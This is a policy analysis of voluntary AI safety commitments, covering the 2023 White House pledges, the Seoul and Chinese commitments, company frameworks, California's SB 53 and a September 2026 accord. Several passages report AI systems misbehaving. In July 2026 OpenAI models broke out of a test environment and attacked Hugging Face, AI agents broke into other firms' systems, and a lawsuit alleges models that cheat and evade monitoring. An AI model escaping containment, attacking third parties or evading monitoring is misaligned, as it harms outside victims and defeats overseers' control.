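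A high score can also overstate what companies did. Companies scored 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, but the researchers gave the points by default to the many companies that make no such content. The eight companies that do make it averaged 83.9%. Every company earned the point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven earned the point for a forum that shares information about risks, and the researchers credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government.

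The text doesn't state what would be enough to fulfil a promise, so the researchers had to supply their own criteria to score it. For example, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of their products. The researchers decided that a company must name such a team and show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. A less demanding reader, who thought it enough to have a team and pay for it, would have passed more companies.

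Some companies had already published their own interpretations of the commitments. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material on what its models can and cannot do, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but received no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Each company's reading is the more convenient one for it, though Meta's is hard to rule out from the wording alone.

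The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about three quarters. Wang and colleagues cite the ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreement. A company and its critics will probably disagree more often, since the scorers worked on the same project, used the same documents and had no commercial interest in the answer.

The study cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. The researchers suspect that the first signatories may have scored higher because they already followed these practices when they signed. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done for each promise, which would help distinguish new practices from those already in place.

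### The Seoul commitments and the company's own limit

Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text calls for a point at which a company must stop. AGORA's database reproduces it in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. They apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so they cover a company that only catches up with the leader, which the White House wording of July 2023 would not.

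Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The company must use the framework to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, give examples, and explain how it chose the thresholds. It must also describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

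That commitment is strongly worded, but applying it requires three judgments: where the threshold lies, whether a model has reached it, and whether the safeguards bring the risk back down. Under the text, the company makes all three, though home governments may have a say in the first "as appropriate". On the third, companies may go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so the assessment is their own. Each company also promises to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models, which it could do by saying that they take no part.

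The thresholds companies later chose for biological weapons show how much this matters. In the extracts METR collected, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives dangerous help, and OpenAI and Meta then each build one that is equally helpful. OpenAI's model would still count as dangerous because the 2021 baseline is fixed, but Meta could argue that its model enables nothing unique.

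Companies can also change their thresholds, because the text allows their approaches to "evolve" if they publish the change and their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a model reaches it, without changing its promise not to deploy. The best argument against doing so is that the text describes the thresholds as "pre-defined", which suggests that a company should set them before it knows the result. Several developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

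At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union, though not China, set themselves the ambition of developing shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields. This suggests that these governments did not think the companies' own thresholds were enough.

Those who welcomed the Seoul text described it differently. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, as saying that the commitments "ensure" that leading companies will provide transparency and accountability. The transparency commitment exempts information that would increase risk, as well as sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosure outweighs the benefit to society. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but thought that regulation would have to accompany it. Computer Weekly also asked the British technology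 ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given a report that three of four developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access they had agreed to. A spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### How many companies have published a framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul text to check because it has a deadline and produces a document. The UK government added signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, and the total later reached twenty. METR counted twelve signatories with published frameworks in March 2025, after the deadline, and still counted only twelve of the twenty in December 2025.

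METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had a framework.

A published framework may lack conditions that the companies promised to include. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. The Seoul promise covers both, so on METR's reading fewer than a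 third of the twenty signatories had written both kinds of condition into their own policies.

In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most signatories had not fully kept their Seoul promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. The Journal of Cyber Policy reported the findings in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Companies never promised in Seoul to meet aviation standards, so these scores are better evidence of the frameworks' quality than of broken promises.

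More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It also found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The timing suggests that the prospect of legal requirements prompted at least some improvements that the voluntary commitments had not.

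### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deploy"

Google, which had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google published no safety report at the launch. In early April, its head of product for Gemini said that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a report once the model was generally available. A short report appeared in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

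In an open letter dated 29 August 2025 and organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, some of them by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

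The two sides used different deployment dates. If Google deployed the model in March, the first report came about three weeks late. If deployment means general availability, which Google announced in June, the report was two months early.

The Seoul commitments refer to "deploying" a model, while the White House text calls for reports on "all new significant model public releases". Neither text defines its term. In ordinary English, a launch open to anyone with an account is a public release, whatever the company calls it. The parliamentarians might therefore have had a stronger case under the White House text, at least on the definition. Google had advertised the model as leading the field on many tests, so the model probably fell within that text's scope even on the narrowest reading.

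The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks "before deploying" a model, but neither it nor the White House text sets a deadline for reporting publicly. This gives Google a better defence than its "experimental" label. If Google did test the model before March, as it claimed, it may have complied with the wording of both commitments. The parliamentarians could still reply that a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for weeks.

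The "experimental" label would matter far more with a dangerous model, because the promise not to "deploy" a model whose risks exceed the threshold uses the same word. If an experimental launch is not a deployment, a company could release such a model to millions of people without breaking that part of the promise. Google has not claimed this, and its statement that it tested the model before launch suggests that it reads the testing duty more strictly than the reporting duty.

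### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul at first. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical, so Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

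The Chinese commitments differ most from the Seoul commitments on limits that a company must not cross. The Seoul text is built around these limits, which are its most demanding part, and the Chinese text gives them much less weight. The Chinese text contains more on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and a specific promise on open-source models, where Chinese companies are strong. Singer suggests that Beijing might have found strict limits too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so it can cover both a promise about catastrophic risks and a promise about data protection.

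The Chinese commitments are presented as self-regulation by a domestic industry, and the Seoul commitments as self-regulation by an international group of companies. But "voluntary" probably means something different to a company in Beijing. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the Chinese effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same circle, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese signatory may therefore read the text as a preview of the law. An American company that signed at the White House in 2023 had less reason to expect a law, although it was also told that one would follow.

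Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks. Two companies, 01.AI and Minimax, did join, but METR lists both, along with Zhipu, among the signatories that had not published a framework.

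## Developers as interpreters of their own promises

Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own safety framework, applies it, interprets it and can rewrite it. By contrast, neither party to a contract can change the text alone, and a court makes the final decision about what it means.

### Breach, reinterpretation and amendment

Suppose a company promises in its framework, "We will install safeguard S before releasing any model with high cyber capability", and then releases such a model without S. It may have broken the promise, read it in a way that made S unnecessary, or changed it beforehand. The release looks the same to outsiders in each case, but they can usually tell which happened by checking what the company published and when.

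| What the company published | What it did |
|---|---|
| A new version without the promise, before the release | Open amendment |
| The same text, and before the release an explanation of why such a model doesn't need S | Applied a reading it already held |
| The same text, and such an explanation only with the release or after it | Reinterpretation |
| The same text, and no explanation that the words can bear | Breach |

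The date of an explanation matters because a company that explains its wording before it has a model to release has less reason to tailor the explanation. A late explanation can still be honest, since people often notice an ambiguity only when a case arises. The hardest part is judging which explanations the wording allows, and for a purely voluntary framework nobody has the authority to decide.

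Amending a promise is more honest than straining to reinterpret it, but it may constrain the company just as little. A company that deletes S a week before the release has told the public the truth and still done what it wanted. It remains bound, at least politically, by any similar promise it made elsewhere.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended frequent revision. He compared the companies' frameworks to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a firm releases to find and fix its faults. Research thorough enough to justify a polished framework could take decades, so he thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. That seems right while companies are still learning to write them. But the number of revisions doesn't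 show whether a framework got stronger or weaker, and competition mostly pushes companies to weaken theirs.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of model capability and the protections each level required. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it "couldn't implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level".

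Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might give up key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Some of what Anthropic had required of itself became advice to the whole industry. The policy opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", keeps the company's own plans in a separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

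Anthropic argued mainly that a careful developer may not make the world safer by stopping alone. Less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models.

A critic can answer that competition was the reason for making the pledge. A company with a comfortable lead can pause at little risk, so a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires one. Anthropic could have taken the less drastic step of keeping the pledge and relying on its old warning if a rival did go ahead without safeguards. Instead, it turned an exception for unusual circumstances into the normal rule.

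Anthropic made this amendment openly, publishing the new text with a date and a version number. Its policy page links to earlier versions, several of them with a "redline" that marks every change, though it lists no redline for version 3.0. Anthropic had published four more versions by 8 July 2026.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the old pledge depended on whether particular protections were in place, which an outsider might have checked.

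### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

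These conditions make the clause narrower than a general licence to follow competitors, and because OpenAI must announce any use of it, outsiders would know. But whether OpenAI can use the clause depends on how much risk it would add, which OpenAI estimates itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and that a rival's unprotected model raises it to 5%. If no rival had released anything, OpenAI's own model would have raised the chance from 1% to 4%, an increase of 3 percentage points. Because attackers can already use the rival's model, releasing OpenAI's model now raises the chance only from 5% to 5.2%, an increase of 0.2 points.

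The Seoul promise not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stay above the threshold makes no exception for what competitors do. Neither company could remove that promise by changing its own framework. If Anthropic released a model above its threshold because a rival was close behind, it would be following its own policy but breaking the Seoul commitment.

OpenAI would have a better defence, because the Seoul commitments let each company define its own threshold. If OpenAI set its limit at 1 percentage point of added risk, the release in the example would be allowed only after the rival's. A reader who takes "severe risks" to mean the danger a model poses by itself would call this a breach. The wording slightly favours that reading, since a limit that rises whenever a rival behaves badly is hard to describe as "pre-defined".

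OpenAI and its critics have also disagreed about whether a model had reached a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that one of the models looked "awfully like" it met the framework's criteria for Critical, the highest level of cyber capability. The founder of the Midas Project thought the same on "a plain reading". At the Critical level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards before development continues.

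OpenAI did not designate a model Critical until 1 September, and that was a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The July attack did involve a previously unknown flaw and no human guidance. But a company could resist the label by arguing that one successful attack doesn't show that a model can exploit flaws across "many" systems, and the framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

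### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier dispute was about what the Preparedness Framework required once a model reached a threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, described it as the first launch that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but chose to treat it as if it did.

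The framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported that month on a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and perhaps also California law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report. Under that clarification, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

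By the test above, this is a reinterpretation, because OpenAI published the explanation with the release and left the framework unchanged. The reading has some logic, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to do damage by going against its developer's wishes, which is what these safeguards are meant to prevent. But OpenAI evidently knew before the launch that the text could be read the other way, since it wrote a clarification. It could have amended the framework first, so that the public saw the narrower duty before a model's compliance depended on it.

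No official finding on the complaint is publicly known, so neither side can claim that an authority has accepted its reading.

### How California can enforce a company's own words

The Midas Project could appeal to the law because of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law firm Jenner & Block called it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bars them from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

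The law affects breach, amendment and reinterpretation differently. A breach can now cost the company money. An amendment remains lawful, but the company must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If the company defends itself with a new reading, a judge may have to decide whether the words can have that meaning. An honest mistake gets some protection, because the ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances.

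A company that must obey its own text has a reason to promise less in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". The separate document may have an innocent explanation, since a legal filing has to cover the subjects the statute lists. Even so, the document people argue about in public may not be the one California can most easily enforce.

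California has also turned to older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

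The suit treats OpenAI's promises as public statements that may be false. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that they are deceptive because OpenAI was developing models that cheat, evade monitoring and attack third parties. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

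### What "pacing the frontier" asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

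Even this modest request meant different things to the people who signed it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the statement was addressed to the government. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

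Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first of these proposals. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

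His essay did not specify how much slower progress should be. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the full plan, and that Musk had named no policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, which would leave each company to decide for itself when to wait. He cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta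 Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a good reason not to let Amodei decide alone what pacing requires, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

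### What the evaluator pledges have produced

The promise of outside evaluators was the most concrete part of the exchange. Amodei had described giving them "ongoing, employee-like access" to check, among other things, whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. The arrangements that followed vary widely.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
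| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Testing models and their behaviour | Early stage, with narrower access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
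| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring of training through models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld information. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

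AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The day they announced this, more than 100 researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant business with the companies and whose pay does not depend on their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

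OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling what it had promised under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

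By the test above, OpenAI has not openly amended Altman's pledge, since it announced no change. It has also not explained how six weeks of limited access counts as "employee-level". The best defence is that these are first steps, and OpenAI does call them a first phase. Altman set no deadline, so a charge of breach may be premature, but it will get stronger if later agreements have the same limits.

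Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October all see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni also recalled evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access when, in his view, Altman had already promised them far more. The three have an obvious grievance, but their view of the agreements matches the published terms.

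### Why plaintiffs call pacing illegal

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the beginnings of the agreement to the employees' statement in July.

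The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself. American antitrust law generally lets a firm decide how much to produce and how fast to improve its products, but restricts agreements between competitors to hold back. So Zuckerberg's approach creates little antitrust risk, while the shared speed limit Amodei wants could create a lot.

Safety may be a weak defence if there was an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. The plaintiffs make nearly the same point about AI, arguing that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and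 Google made illegal deal*).

It is harder to show that the companies agreed on anything. Competitors who express similar opinions, or even act alike, have not necessarily made an agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which needn't slow OpenAI's progress. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" contains no terms he could keep or break. The plaintiffs therefore need to read the September statements as a firm mutual commitment, while the companies are safest in court if the statements committed them to very little.

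Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They may have had different work in mind, since a company can let in evaluators on its own but needs other companies to agree on a common pace. Without a waiver, companies that want a common pace have a legal reason to keep its terms vague, even though a precise limit would be much easier to check.

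## The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord, a single page subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. Most of it concerns how each company should check its own models, and it sets no common pace for AI development. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices.

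### The four layers

The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits". The table follows the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | What makes controls "robust", and whose intentions count |
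| Internal team | To empower staff to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | What powers the team has, and whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" | Who is independent, and what standard the outsider applies |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Who is independent, and how quickly the company must act |

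The strictest verb is "ensure", which appears in the promise about hacking. The signatories had a reason to single out hacking, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Read literally, the promise makes any further break-in a failure, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. A company would probably reply that nobody can guarantee there will be no break-ins and that its real duty is to have robust controls. The word "unintended" is also ambiguous, because the text doesn't specify whose intention matters. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, the user intended the break-in but the developer didn't.

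Controls can also be "operating as intended" without being good enough. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons. If the filter blocks 60%, it is operating as intended, and an auditor could approve it without mentioning the other 40%. A stricter auditor could object that such a filter isn't "robust", but the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no detailed standards for what auditors must test. It also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits that have little in common.

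The National Law Review compares the arrangement to the audits of banks and public companies. But the auditors of American listed companies must follow detailed rules about their other business with a client, and they sign an opinion that investors can read. An evaluator that the company chooses, pays and can replace would probably count as independent under the Accord. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose because it avoids the pitfalls of government licensing. That is a fair point about licensing, but a company that can choose any auditor can also choose a lenient one. The independence of board members is just as hard to judge. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore choose the directors.

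The text names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditors' reports. Companies don't have to publish the reports or send them to the government, even though the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company must see that it is "remediated". The Accord sets no deadline for this, and the company doesn't have to withdraw the model in the meantime. All six companies had already made the stricter Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks stay above the threshold, and that promise still stands alongside the Accord.

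### Measures that may become law "over time"

The signatories wrote that "over time" it may make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations. This sentence commits nobody to supporting a law, gives no date or triggering event for legislation, and makes nobody responsible for deciding when to legislate. In 2023 the White House was much more definite that binding rules would follow.

Supporters of regulation can still use the sentence, since a president who had campaigned against tougher controls accepted in writing that a law might make sense. Opponents can use it too, because the four steps are procedures that the companies chose for themselves, so a law that copied them would not limit what models can do or require anyone to get a licence. Such a law might also displace stricter state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation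 and Security* (2026) lists among the administration's achievements an executive order against the "inconsistent and costly" effects of varying state laws. The Accord's four steps do not deal with state law, so displacing state laws is only one possible reason for an opponent of regulation to favour codifying them.

The companies added that they are committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required". An opponent of legislation can infer that a law is unnecessary because companies will do both anyway, while a supporter can infer that a law would require almost nothing new of the signatories and would also cover the companies that didn't sign.

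### How opponents and supporters of regulation could both sign

Trump and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the accord. Trump had spent weeks before the summit attacking tougher controls on AI, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. He had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Amodei had called for slower progress in AI capabilities less than three weeks before the signing.

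Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but he also argued that the industry could largely police itself. A constitution normally sets up institutions to enforce it, whereas on Trump's account the companies judge whether they have met their own moral duty. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, as Hindustan Times reported, but didn't mention a law. In a post that The Western Journal reproduced, he added that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, preferred the Accord to waiting for an international agreement. Someone could share that preference and still think the Accord weak, since an international agreement might take years.

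In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball likewise took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

The signatories could agree on audits for different reasons, much like the people in Sunstein's legal disputes. Amodei wanted outsiders to check what companies were doing. Trump could accept audits because the Accord gave no new power to a government agency, and Zuckerberg could because it left Meta free to decide when to slow down. They still disagreed about a law and about the pace of development, so they postponed the first question and left the second out of the Accord. Signing also required little of Trump, because companies made all four promises.

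The Accord leaves out the government's role, and critics disagree about why that is a problem. Those who want regulation object that nobody can punish a company for ignoring the Accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries instead that the Accord doesn't limit how the government might punish companies. Cato asks which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a company that passes its audit would be safe from legal action, and whether officials might respond with export controls, which in its view have already acted as a market ban on some of Anthropic's models. Both objections are reasonable, because the Accord gives officials no new powers but doesn't restrict the ones they already have.

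The Accord also has gaps in its membership. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. The Cato Institute points out that a new developer could also ignore the Accord. Courts might come to treat it as the standard that any careful developer should meet, but that would take years of litigation and would hold smaller companies to rules they had no part in writing.

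### What the December dates settled

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. CNA reported the milestones from the White House's statement.

| Milestone | Verb | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team and an external auditor | "agreed to" | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company can name them |
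| An announced process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed to" | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement exists |
| A board committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim to" | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company discloses the meeting |
| Minimum internal standards for controls | "committed to" | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |

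"Agreed" comes from the news report and the other two verbs from the White House, so the difference between "agreed" and "committed" shouldn't carry much weight. The firmest verb applies to standards that a company could keep entirely private, which makes that promise hard to check.

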